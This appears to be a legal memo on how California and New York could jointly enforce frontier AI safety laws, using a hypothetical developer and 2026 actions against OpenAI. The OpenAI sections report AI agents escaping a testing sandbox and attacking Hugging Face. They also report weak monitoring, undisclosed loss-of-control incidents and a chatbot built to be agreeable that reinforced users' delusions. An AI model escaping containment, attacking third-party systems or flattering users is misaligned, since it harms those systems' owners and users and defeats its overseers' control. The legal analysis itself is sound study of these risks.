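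In November 2021, a bipartisan group of attorneys general announced that it was investigating Meta over how Instagram affects young people. On 24 October 2023, 33 states, including California and New York, filed one complaint against Meta in federal court in Northern California. They accused the company of designing features to keep children using its products and of misleading the public about the dangers. Other states, including Massachusetts and Tennessee, sued in their own courts the same day. In October 2024, the federal judge narrowed the claims but let most of the joint case continue.

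This case is a closer model for Fernhill because the states combined claims under their own consumer protection laws with a claim under the federal law on children's online privacy. The federal claim let them sue together in one court. Bonta and James could investigate together in the same way, but they would need some other basis for federal jurisdiction to file a similar joint complaint. Nearly two years also passed between the announcement and the lawsuit, so a joint investigation could easily outlast California's probable one-year limit.

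In 2018, the Associated Press reported that Google kept recording some users' movements after they had turned off the Location History setting. On 14 November 2022, 40 states, including New York, settled with Google for $391.5 million after an investigation led by Oregon and Nebraska. California investigated separately and announced its own $93 million settlement on 14 September 2023.

Both settlements required Google to tell users more about location tracking. California's also required an internal privacy group to review important changes to certain disclosures. California settled ten months later but received far more than the average state's share of the joint settlement. Other differences between the cases may explain part of the gap, so the figures do not prove that a state gets more money by working alone. Still, a company cannot assume that a settlement with dozens of states will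 include California.

The Google case is the most realistic precedent for Fernhill if the offices disagree about the accident. Bonta and James could compare evidence, reach separate settlements months apart and still impose similar duties. The states' actions against OpenAI in 2026 are a more recent test of how they cooperate in AI cases.

### The attorneys general's AI task force

On 13 November 2025, Attorneys General Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, announced an AI task force for attorneys general. They formed it with the Attorney General Alliance, which is separate from the National Association of Attorneys General. OpenAI and Microsoft were the task force's first industry participants. The task force is meant to identify new risks, develop basic safeguards for AI developers and give attorneys general a standing forum to follow the technology.

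No statute gives the group power to issue subpoenas, sue or impose penalties, and it cannot issue binding interpretations of either frontier AI act. It does not appear to have announced an investigation of any developer. Members could meet there and later decide to investigate together, but each would use its own state's powers.

An older task force is an example of a more direct role. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) created it for antitrust in 1983, and its functions include assisting multistate investigations and lawsuits, according to *Multistate investigations and litigation*. Its members are antitrust lawyers from attorneys general's offices, and NAAG's *Multistate Task Force* describes it as responsible for coordinating the states' joint antitrust litigation.

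The AI task force could not easily do the same work with developers present. If Bonta's and James's lawyers discussed their case against Fernhill there, they could lose the confidentiality that their common-interest agreement is meant to protect. OpenAI's participation would be even more awkward if the case were against OpenAI itself. But the companies can explain how their systems work and whether a proposed safeguard is practical, which is useful in a forum that writes voluntary standards.

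Those standards could eventually affect enforcement. Both frontier AI acts require a safety framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry consensus best practices". If Fernhill made a firm commitment in its framework to one of the task force's safeguards and then did not comply, either attorney general could sue.

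## How the states pursued OpenAI in 2026

About a year after OpenAI joined the attorneys general's AI task force, at least eleven states had sued the company, and a coalition of a reported 42 states had subpoenaed it. None could use the New York act, which was not yet in force. The episode is still the closest real counterpart to Fernhill's case, because many attorneys general acted against one frontier developer within six months.

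### Which actions California and New York joined

New York worked mainly through coalitions, while California investigated and sued alone.

| Date in 2026 | Action | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | A coalition reported at 42 states subpoenas OpenAI | Not confirmed | Yes; reportedly served the subpoena |
| June | Florida sues | No | No |
| 3 August | Fifteen states led by Iowa send a letter | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
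| 23 September | 26 attorneys general write to Congress | Not confirmed | Yes, as leader |
| 30 September | California subpoenas OpenAI | Yes, alone | No |
| 14 October | Eight states sue | No | No |
| October | Texas sues | No | No |
| 16 November | California sues | Yes, alone | No |

California may have belonged to one or more of the three coalitions, so Bonta and James may have worked together more than the table shows.

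The coalition had already subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into other matters before the incident that led California to sue. In that incident, in July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The two letters had less force than the subpoena because a court can enforce only the subpoena. The letter that James led also went to Congress rather than to a company.

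Bonta had opened his own investigation of the intrusion by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. He already had some influence over OpenAI's security through a binding agreement that the company signed before he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement's security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. James was not a party to it. On the day Bonta served his subpoena, Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026) that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

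### The suits over ChatGPT

In the October suits, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to win people's trust. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped some users plan violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

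These states coordinated their suits but filed each one in a different state court. The joint complaint against Meta in 2023 put most of the states' claims before one federal judge. OpenAI instead faces eight judges, who can reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. California and New York would probably also have to file separate suits in their own state courts under their frontier AI acts.

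Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the suing states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models can be shown to align with human values. Neither frontier AI act contains such a restriction. A developer that complies with both acts could still face a stricter demand from a state that has no frontier AI law, although a judge might doubt that a consumer protection statute allows such an order.

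Two other states filed similar cases. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued in June under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, over harms including suicides and mass shootings. Texas sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

Of the ten states that sued over ChatGPT, only Arizona has a Democratic attorney general. Bonta and James are both Democrats, so party politics is more likely to keep them out of that mainly Republican group than to divide them.

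### What California alleges

Bonta's suit is about how OpenAI tests its models before release. He filed it in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI Group PBC, the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. He also listed 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that lets a plaintiff add people or companies later.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Attorney General Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the July intrusion, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped the testing environment. OpenAI's account partly supports this, since the company has said it learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face told it days later. KQED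 reported in July that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI linked it to the company's tests.

Second, the complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when it did not follow its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, one of the broken promises was in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Bonta alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous, robust monitoring system that the framework called for.

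OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The difference does not prove deception, because a company may have no duty to publish every incident. It would support Bonta's case much more strongly if OpenAI had implied that its public list was complete. The total is also a poor guide to how serious the incidents were, since a brief escape that harmed nobody may count the same as the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give him details of all the incidents.

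The phrase "lost control" could matter in later cases under the frontier AI acts, which do not define it. The complaint's introduction applies it to agents that got past OpenAI's limits and monitoring, which is closer to the broad reading of "loss of control" than to the narrow one. Bonta's position under other laws does not settle what the California act means. But if OpenAI used the same words in its answers to his office, it would have a harder time arguing later that a developer loses control only when it cannot stop a model at all.

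Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats the alleged obstruction as central to the case. Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoenas first. Instead he sued 47 days after the 30 September subpoena, which gave him the ordinary powers of a party to a lawsuit, including the power to question OpenAI's employees under oath.

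### What California wants from the court

Bonta wants orders that would make OpenAI stop the practices he calls unlawful and remove the danger to the public. He is also asking for restitution of any money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

The orders probably matter more than the penalties. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Counting a violation for every person who read a misleading statement could produce a far larger total. An order requiring outside approval of OpenAI's test environments, for example, could slow its research for years.

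### How OpenAI has responded

OpenAI gave its own account of the intrusion in a report on 26 August, before Bonta sued. The company acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised parts of its research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. It said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

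OpenAI also said the incident had not affected customer data, its products or its services. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets on its platform. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but a court might ask whether an ordinary reader would have understood that.

On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI could use the announcement to argue that a court order is unnecessary. Bonta could answer that the company acted only after months of investigation and could end the voluntary monitoring at any time.

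A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal response was not due before 16 December. There appears to have been no ruling or settlement by 6 December. In a newsletter published on 22 November, Bonta repeated his accusation that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

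### Whether the suit uses the California act

The caption of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Bonta could still plead a breach of the California act as part of his unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful" business practice and courts let plaintiffs prove one by showing a violation of almost any other law.

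It is unconfirmed whether he did. The complaint's introduction does not mention the act, and neither do the accounts of the suit by Xinhua, Johnson and Headwaters Wire. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage on the suit's legal basis that refers to consumer protection and public nuisance. These omissions suggest that the act is at most a minor part of the case.

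The allegation about the Preparedness Framework would fit a developer's duty under the act to follow its own framework. Bonta might have left out that claim because he would have to prove exactly what the framework required and when. If he did leave it out, he could still try to add it. A one-year limit probably applies, which would give him until about July 2027 to bring a claim over monitoring failures in July 2026.

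### Why an attorney general might prefer the older laws

Bonta's explanation is that California's bans on harming the public and deceiving consumers are long-standing, even if OpenAI's technology is new. The older laws also give him several practical advantages.

California's Unfair Competition Law covers more conduct than its frontier AI act because it does not require an injury, a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. Cal OES had already said publicly that the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable under the act. Bonta could have disagreed, but his first case under the act would then have started with a dispute between two state offices.

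California can challenge false statements more easily under its older Unfair Competition Law than under its frontier AI act. The act bans false statements only on certain subjects and has a good-faith exception. Under the older law, a statement on any subject can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. A careless assurance about how securely OpenAI runs its tests could therefore break the older law, even if the assurance had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

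The older laws, such as the Unfair Competition Law, offer more than a penalty. The act's enforcement section provides a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law, but it does not mention restitution or orders to change a company's practices. Bonta appears to want changes in how OpenAI tests its models, and the older laws give a court clearer power to order them.

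Judges are familiar with claims such as public nuisance, but no court has interpreted the California act. If Bonta loses on public nuisance, the act will still be intact, but if he lost the first case under the act because a judge read "loss of control" narrowly, the act would be weaker against every other developer.

The older laws carry risks too, and public nuisance is the less certain of the two claims. In California, a public nuisance must interfere substantially and unreasonably with the rights of a community or a considerable number of people. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies had to pay toward removing it from older houses.

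Unlike the paint, which was still on the walls when the court ruled, the July intrusion ended within days, so Bonta has to show that OpenAI's testing method is a continuing danger. He points to similar attacks on other organizations. His office's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI could answer that it has already fixed the problem. It also paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, but according to Headwaters Wire the pause ended on 1 October, the day after Bonta's subpoena.

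OpenAI may also defend its monitoring as normal for the industry. Johnson notes that METR and similar nonprofits have told Congress that many frontier AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. That would help OpenAI argue that it behaved reasonably, but it would be a weak defense against the claim that OpenAI promised something better than it delivered.

OpenAI could also base a defense on the California act itself, arguing that lawmakers decided which AI incidents should have legal consequences and left this one out. It could cite *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Company* (1999), in which the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that another statute permits. The argument looks weak, because the court also held that the statute must clearly permit the conduct, not merely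 fail to forbid it, and the California act does not permit careless testing of models.

Private plaintiffs can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but unlike Bonta, they must show that they lost money or property. Four days before Bonta sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opened a case by four nonprofit groups against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the same court. If the court lets the nonprofits proceed, a settlement with the state may not end OpenAI's dispute over the same incident.

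### How much the states coordinated

The states that sued on 14 October closely coordinated their timing and allegations. California sued alone, and New York appears not to have sued OpenAI over the intrusion. James did not need to wait for the New York act, because she could already sue under the state's general laws against deception and persistent illegality in business. She may have thought California was better placed to sue a San Francisco company, or her office may still be investigating, so its silence does not show that she disagreed with Bonta about the facts.

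Working alone let Bonta move quickly. He sued about ten weeks after reports of his investigation appeared, whereas the joint case against Meta took nearly two years to reach court. Part of the difference is that OpenAI had published its own report on the intrusion before Bonta served his subpoena of 30 September, and that he did not have to prove a slow effect on the health of millions of children.

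His suit also made some of his evidence available to every other state, which saves them some work even if they never formally cooperate with him. James doesn't need a common-interest agreement or a report from Cal OES to learn that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control. She can demand OpenAI's own list of those incidents and ask why it disclosed only 27.

None of these suits has tested whether California and New York would interpret the same statutory wording differently, because only California had a frontier AI act in force and Bonta seems not to have relied on it. The October suits have not tested this either, because the states that filed them used general consumer protection laws and complained about a different product.

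That could change from 1 January. If OpenAI's agents escaped again in February 2027 because the company had not installed monitoring that its framework firmly promised, James could for the first time sue over the broken promise, provided the model had the required link to New York. Bonta could bring the same claim under California's act, as well as his older claims.

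## Counting penalties when both states sue

If Bonta and James both sue Fernhill over its three breaches, the most they could win in total under the frontier AI acts is between $5 million and $10 million. The exact maximum depends on two open questions: whether Fernhill's incident report reached California late, and whether New York's higher ceiling for a "subsequent" violation applies to several breaches in one lawsuit.

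### The amounts in the two acts

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million "per subsequent violation", according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). The December version of New York's law had maximums ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster.

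DIGIT's own registration fines are smaller. A company that filed its disclosure statement 90 days late could owe $90,000, at $1,000 a day. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), DIGIT can also charge "an amount equal to the assessments owed", meaning the company's unpaid share of DIGIT's costs. It is unclear whether this is the debt itself or a second payment of the same size, so a company that owed $200,000 might have to pay $200,000 or $400,000. These penalties are in addition to any that James wins. Fernhill registered and paid on time, so it owes DIGIT nothing.

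### How severity sets the amount

Both acts base the penalty on "the severity of the violation", but neither defines that phrase. California's Unfair Competition Law, by contrast, directs courts to consider specific factors, including how long the misconduct lasted, whether it was willful and how much the defendant is worth. Fernhill could argue that its parent company's wealth is irrelevant under the frontier AI acts, because skipping a test is no more severe when a rich company does it. An attorney general would reply that a penalty has to be large enough to deter. The wording fits Fernhill's argument better, but a judge has a lot of freedom to choose an amount below the ceiling.

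Neither penalty section requires proof that the company meant to break the law. Intent will mostly affect the size of the penalty. If Fernhill's executives knew on 15 February that nobody outside the company had tested the new version, and released it anyway, the penalty should be near the maximum. If the evaluators tested it in March and found nothing new, Fernhill would ask for a lower penalty, although that result would not undo the violation.

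Developers will also argue that their failures are common in the industry. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's November suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). That argument might reduce a penalty for a technical failure that nobody yet knows how to prevent. It would do little to reduce Fernhill's penalty, because Fernhill could have avoided its failure by waiting for its evaluators.

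New York's clause on blaming others for a harm could affect the size of the penalty. If James sought a high penalty for the late report because a technician was hurt, Fernhill could answer that the laboratory machine's manufacturer had left out an emergency brake. The report would still be late, but James would have less reason to call the violation severe. Nothing in California's act stops Fernhill from making the same argument there.

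### The ceiling for Fernhill

All three breaches count in New York, but the late report counts in California only if Fernhill "discovered" the accident on 1 March rather than 10 March.

| | California: report on time ($2 million) | California: report late ($3 million) |
|---|---|---|
| New York: "subsequent" requires an earlier judgment ($3 million) | $5 million | $6 million |
| New York: later breaches in one suit count ($7 million) | $9 million | $10 million |

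New York's $7 million is $1 million for the first violation, the skipped test, and $3 million each for the announcement and the late report. All these totals apply only if the accident was a "loss of control". Otherwise, Fernhill had no duty to report it to either state, and the combined ceiling falls to $4 million or $6 million.

### Whether "subsequent" requires an earlier judgment

James has the simpler reading. A subsequent violation is one that comes after another, and the act does not mention an earlier judgment. Lawmakers can require one explicitly, as they did in another New York statute, published by the New York State Senate, that increases the punishment "upon a subsequent conviction". Another statute on the same site allows $100 for the first violation and $200 for "each violation thereafter", up to a total of $1,000. That limit makes most sense if a court can add up several violations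 in one case.

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Deal v. United States* (1993) also helps James. It concerned a federal law that set a longer prison term for a "second or subsequent conviction" for using a gun in a violent crime. Thomas Deal had robbed six banks and received all six convictions in one trial. The court held that five of them counted as "second or subsequent" and upheld his 105-year sentence. Congress later changed the law to require an earlier final conviction. New York courts do not have to follow *Deal*, but James could point out that "violation", the word in her statute, is even easier to read her way than "conviction".

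Fernhill would answer that the higher ceiling is for companies that ignored a first penalty. Nobody had penalized or even warned Fernhill before its second breach. Courts also tend to read unclear penalty laws in the defendant's favor. And under James's reading, the skipped test oddly gets the lowest ceiling because it happened first, even though it may be Fernhill's most serious breach.

Fernhill can also argue that its reading fits the amendment's history. Morrison Foerster says the new amounts bring New York's penalties closer to California's. If "subsequent" requires an earlier judgment, the ceiling for three breaches is $3 million in both states. On James's reading, New York's ceiling is more than twice as high. But lawmakers kept some difference between the states, and her reading still seems slightly better because it adds nothing to the text. DIGIT might settle the question with a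 rule.

### Whether a California judgment could raise New York's ceiling

Suppose Bonta wins a judgment over the skipped test in January 2028, and Fernhill skips another promised test that March. If James has not yet sued, can she use the California judgment to seek $3 million for the new breach?

James probably could not get the higher ceiling for the 2028 breach by relying on the California judgment alone, because New York's penalty section covers failures under New York's article, not violations of California's act. She would have a better argument if she proved that the 2027 test also violated New York's article, which it did. On her reading, "subsequent" does not require an earlier judgment, so the 2028 breach would then have the higher ceiling whether or not California had sued. If "subsequent" does require a judgment, she would need one from New York.

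A California judgment over conduct in 2026 could not count as Fernhill's first violation in New York, because the New York act was not yet in force. The act sets no time limit on counting earlier violations, so a breach in 2027 might still raise the maximum penalty for one in 2037. By contrast, one New York product law, in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, General Business Law*, has a higher penalty for a repeat violation only within "any twelve month period".

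### Counting by day, document or model

Neither act defines "violation", so the attorneys general have room to count one mistake as several violations. The table shows the maximum penalties Fernhill could face if they did, changing one fact or counting method at a time.

| Method of counting | California | New York, if "subsequent" requires a judgment | New York, if later breaches count |
|---|---|---|---|
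| One violation for each of the three breaches | $2 million or $3 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| By model: Fernhill skipped the test for two models | $3 million or $4 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| By document: the false claim appeared in three documents | $4 million or $5 million | $5 million | $13 million |
| By day: each day that the report was late | $2 million or $6 million | $18 million | $52 million |

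Counting by day has by far the largest effect in New York because the report was 16 days late there, compared with at most four in California. It is also the hardest method to defend, because New York's lawmakers write daily penalties into the law when they want them. The state's law on AI companions allows up to $15,000 per day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703*, and the product law makes each day a separate violation. The frontier AI act itself counts DIGIT's registration penalties by day. The section James would use doesn't, so a court should treat one late report as one violation.

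Counting by model is more convincing. Fernhill promised to test any new or substantially modified model, so releasing two untested models breaks that promise twice. Fernhill could reply that the penalty is for failing "to comply with its own frontier AI framework", which might describe one failure however many promises the company broke. But under that reading, a developer that had already broken one promise could break others without further penalty.

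Violations are harder to count when they involve documents. Both acts penalize a developer that "makes a statement", so a false claim in a blog post and another in a letter to customers look like two violations. But if a developer copied one false sentence onto three pages of its website, a court might count only one violation.

An attorney general could also try to count the late report as two violations. Each framework must describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents. If Fernhill promised in its framework to report them on time, the delay would violate both the reporting duty and the framework. Fernhill would argue that this is a single failure, and a judge who agreed could count it once or set a low penalty for the second violation.

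### How the total compares with revenue

Every large frontier developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting its affiliates, so $10 million is always less than 2 percent of its revenue. For Fernhill and its parent, which had combined revenue of $750 million in 2026, it is about 1.3 percent, or about five days of revenue. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue would take in $10 million in less than nine hours.

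The maximum penalty for a single breach may be too low to change a company's decision. If skipping the test had been Fernhill's only breach, it would have risked $1 million in each state. If the new version had brought in an extra $150,000 a day, releasing it two weeks early would have earned $2.1 million, slightly more than both penalties together. A company that is sued also pays legal fees and loses customers' trust, which may worry it more than the penalty does.

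After a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the California act in February 2026, Nolan reported that a violation could expose the company to "millions of dollars". California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a penalty that large would take at least two violations, and ten would cost at most $10 million.

### Why both states may punish the same breach

The Fifth Amendment's ban on trying or punishing a person twice for the same offense does not protect Fernhill. That ban applies only to criminal punishment, and in *Hudson v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court held that courts can treat a penalty the legislature calls civil as criminal only on the clearest proof.

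Two states can prosecute even a criminal defendant for the same killing. Larry Heath hired two men to kill his wife. They kidnapped her from the couple's home in Alabama, and her body was found in Georgia. Heath pleaded guilty to murder in Georgia, and Alabama then convicted him of murder during a kidnapping. In *Heath v. Alabama* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed both convictions because each state has its own power to make and enforce laws, so a person who breaks the laws of two states commits two offenses.

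The same reasoning applies more easily to civil penalties. Fernhill has little basis to object that two penalties for the late report punish one act, since it owed separate reports to two offices. Its objection is stronger for the announcement, which was a single statement on one website.

### Constitutional limits on the amount

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and since *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) it has clearly bound the states. A fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the offense. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the government could not take all of the $357,144 in cash that a man had tried to fly out of the country without reporting. The money was legal, and his failure to report it had deprived the government only of information.

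Fernhill could compare its late report to that silence. The danger had passed before the report was due, and New York learned of it just 16 days late. But the reporting duty exists to provide prompt information, and a penalty of a few million dollars would not seriously hurt a company of Fernhill's size. The argument would be much stronger against the $48 million that New York's daily counting could produce for one late report.

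California's courts have upheld far larger sums. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court approved $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set $1,250 for each deceptive communication, and the appeals court reduced the number of violations but not the rate. The court found the total constitutional partly because it was less than 1 percent of the company's net worth. By that comparison, Fernhill's penalties under the frontier AI acts would probably be constitutional too.

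It is unclear whether a New York court would count California's penalty when it compares the fine with the offense. Fernhill should ask the court to count it anyway, because a judge who rejects the constitutional argument may still accept California's penalty as a reason to lower the fine.

The Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause also limits how far a state may punish conduct in other states. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages to a man whose new car BMW had secretly repainted. The jury had apparently multiplied his $4,000 loss by about 1,000 cars sold across the country. The Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish BMW for sales in other states that were lawful there, and that even the $2 million left after an appeal was too much. Under *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a state generally cannot punish out-of-state conduct even if it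 was unlawful where it occurred.

Both cases were about punitive damages, so a court might apply them less strictly to penalties capped by statute. They still suggest that James should not ask the court to punish Fernhill for the technician's injury, which happened in San Francisco. She can seek a penalty for Fernhill's failure to report to New York, and can use the injury to show why the report mattered. If she counted violations by the number of people who read the announcement, she should count only readers in New York.

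### No automatic credit for the other state's penalty

Neither act has an offset rule requiring a court to subtract what a company has already paid another state. Under both acts, as published by the California Legislature and the New York State Senate, the new duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. An attorney general could cite that provision to argue against such a reduction.

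A judge can still take the other state's penalty into account by choosing a lower amount. Suppose a California court orders Fernhill to pay $1.5 million over the test and the announcement, and James then seeks the maximum for the same two breaches. Fernhill could argue that the first penalty had already given it reason to change. James would answer that New York's act ties penalties to the severity of "the violation," so the judge can't consider what another state collected. Her answer is stronger for the late report, because the California judgment doesn't cover it.

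### What the older laws could add

Both states could also seek penalties under laws other than their frontier AI acts. Bonta could add a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation that can be combined with penalties under other California laws. James could use New York's law against deceptive business practices, which allows up to $5,000 per violation. If 1,000 people in each state had read Fernhill's announcement before subscribing, and the courts counted each reader as a violation, these claims could add $2.5 million in California and $5 million in New York. The combined maximum would rise from $10 million to $17.5 million.

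The older laws' lower amounts can therefore produce higher totals, depending on what the court counts. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. At California's rate, each defendant would owe at most $2,500 if the court counted the attack as one violation, and at most $1.75 million if it counted each agent's part separately. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI over ChatGPT, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, has said the total could reach billions of dollars, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). A total of $1 billion would require at least 100,000 violations.

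Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets James seek restitution, damages, and orders to stop repeated or persistent fraud or illegality, but it does not set a penalty. The state's highest court confirmed in *People v. Greenberg* (2016) that she can also make a defendant surrender its profits. Conduct counts as "repeated" if it affects more than one person, so a single announcement with many readers may be enough. Fernhill could have to give up the $2.1 million it earned by releasing the new version early. If a tenth of that came from New York customers, James would have the clearest claim to $210,000.

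Fernhill might argue that lawmakers did not intend the attorney general to use section 63(12) for breaches of the frontier AI act. Another article of New York law, on the New York State Senate site, treats repeated violations of that article as "persistent fraud or illegality" under section 63(12) and adds $500 for each violation. The frontier AI act has no such provision. The December version of the act let the attorney general seek court orders, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), but the amended penalty section omits them.

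James has the stronger argument. Section 63(12) already covers illegality in business, even when the statute violated doesn't mention it, and the amended act preserves remedies under existing law. She would still have to prove the illegality was repeated or persistent, which could be difficult if she sued over the late report alone.

Large awards under section 63(12) can also conflict with the Eighth Amendment. In August 2025, a New York appeals court threw out an order for roughly half a billion dollars, including interest, that James had won against Donald Trump, his company and other defendants. The lead opinion called the order an excessive fine. James appealed, so a lawyer should check for a later ruling before relying on the decision.

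### How a joint settlement avoids double payment

Neither act requires a court to credit Fernhill for what it pays the other state, so the surest way to get credit is to negotiate it. Suppose Fernhill pays Bonta $1.5 million over the test and the announcement. James then asks for $4 million, of which $3 million is for those two breaches and $1 million is for the late report. If her settlement credits the full $1.5 million, Fernhill pays New York $2.5 million, for a total of $4 million across both states. Without the credit, the total is $5.5 million.

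The offices could reach the same result at once by agreeing on $4 million and dividing it. If they split the $3 million for the shared breaches equally, each state would get $1.5 million, and New York would keep the other $1 million because only it is settling a claim over the report. Bonta might want more if his lawyers did most of the work. He might also be unwilling to sign first unless the agreement gives California any better terms that New York later obtains.

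The agreement should label each payment as a penalty, restitution or the states' costs. Fernhill cannot deduct a penalty from its federal taxable income, but it may be able to deduct restitution if the agreement identifies it as restitution. If the states let Fernhill spend part of the money on outside testing, they should specify whether the same $500,000 of testing counts toward both settlements.

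A credit is of little use if the state that gave it can sue again. Fernhill therefore needs each state to sign a release, which is a promise not to bring further claims over the conduct it describes. The two releases should cover the same breaches and dates, and should also protect Fernhill's parent. They should cover the older laws too, because if Bonta released only his claims under the frontier AI act, he could still sue over the announcement under the Unfair Competition Law.

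A release signed by a state's attorney general might not stop other public offices from seeking penalties. James's release might not prevent DIGIT from imposing a registration penalty, so a company facing one should ask the Department of Financial Services to sign too. In California, district attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue for penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. The California Supreme Court held in *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020) that the law let one county's district attorney seek penalties for violations throughout the state. Bonta's release should specify whether it covers claims that local prosecutors could bring on behalf of the public.

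Fernhill would also want James to agree that the settlement does not count as a "first violation". She has good reason to refuse, because the higher maximum penalty for a later violation would give Fernhill a stronger motive to keep its promises. They might compromise by leaving the question open, with Fernhill admitting nothing. If Fernhill broke the New York act again, James would have to prove one of the 2027 breaches before she could seek $3 million for the new one.

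## How a developer chooses between one standard and two

Fernhill could have avoided all three of its breaches by deciding in advance how to comply with both acts. A developer can follow the stricter state's reading everywhere, keep separate procedures for California and New York, or promise less in its safety framework so that there is less to breach. Most developers will probably combine these options, because the best one depends on the duty.

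### Which option works for which duty

| Duty | Stricter rule everywhere | Separate procedures | Promising less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Works | Possible but risky | No effect, because the acts set the deadlines |
| Safety framework | Works | Impractical | Works, within limits |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Works: send both states a summary every three months | Works, if each schedule meets that state's conditions | Little effect |
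| Registration | Not applicable | Unavoidable, because only New York requires it | No effect |
| Protection for safety staff | Works: protect staff in every state | Possible | No effect |

Incident reporting is the easiest duty to unify, since one 72-hour rule meets both states' requirements. Following it would have spared Fernhill the dispute over "discovering". It would also have prevented the dispute over "loss of control", because neither act penalizes an unnecessary report. The drawback of reporting more events is that investigators may ask more questions.

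Separate frameworks would gain Fernhill very little. It could post one for each state, but both acts require a framework that applies to the developer's frontier models, and Fernhill has only one model. Where the frameworks differed, it would have to keep whichever promise was stricter each time it released a new version in both states. Morrison Foerster advises companies preparing for the New York act to check whether they can reuse their current frameworks.

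Fernhill could instead release a new version later in New York than elsewhere. Suppose James insists that outside evaluators test the exact version customers receive, Bonta accepts a test of a nearly finished one, and a new test takes four days. If the new version brings in an extra $150,000 a day, a tenth of it from New York, delaying the release everywhere costs $600,000, while delaying it only in New York costs $60,000.

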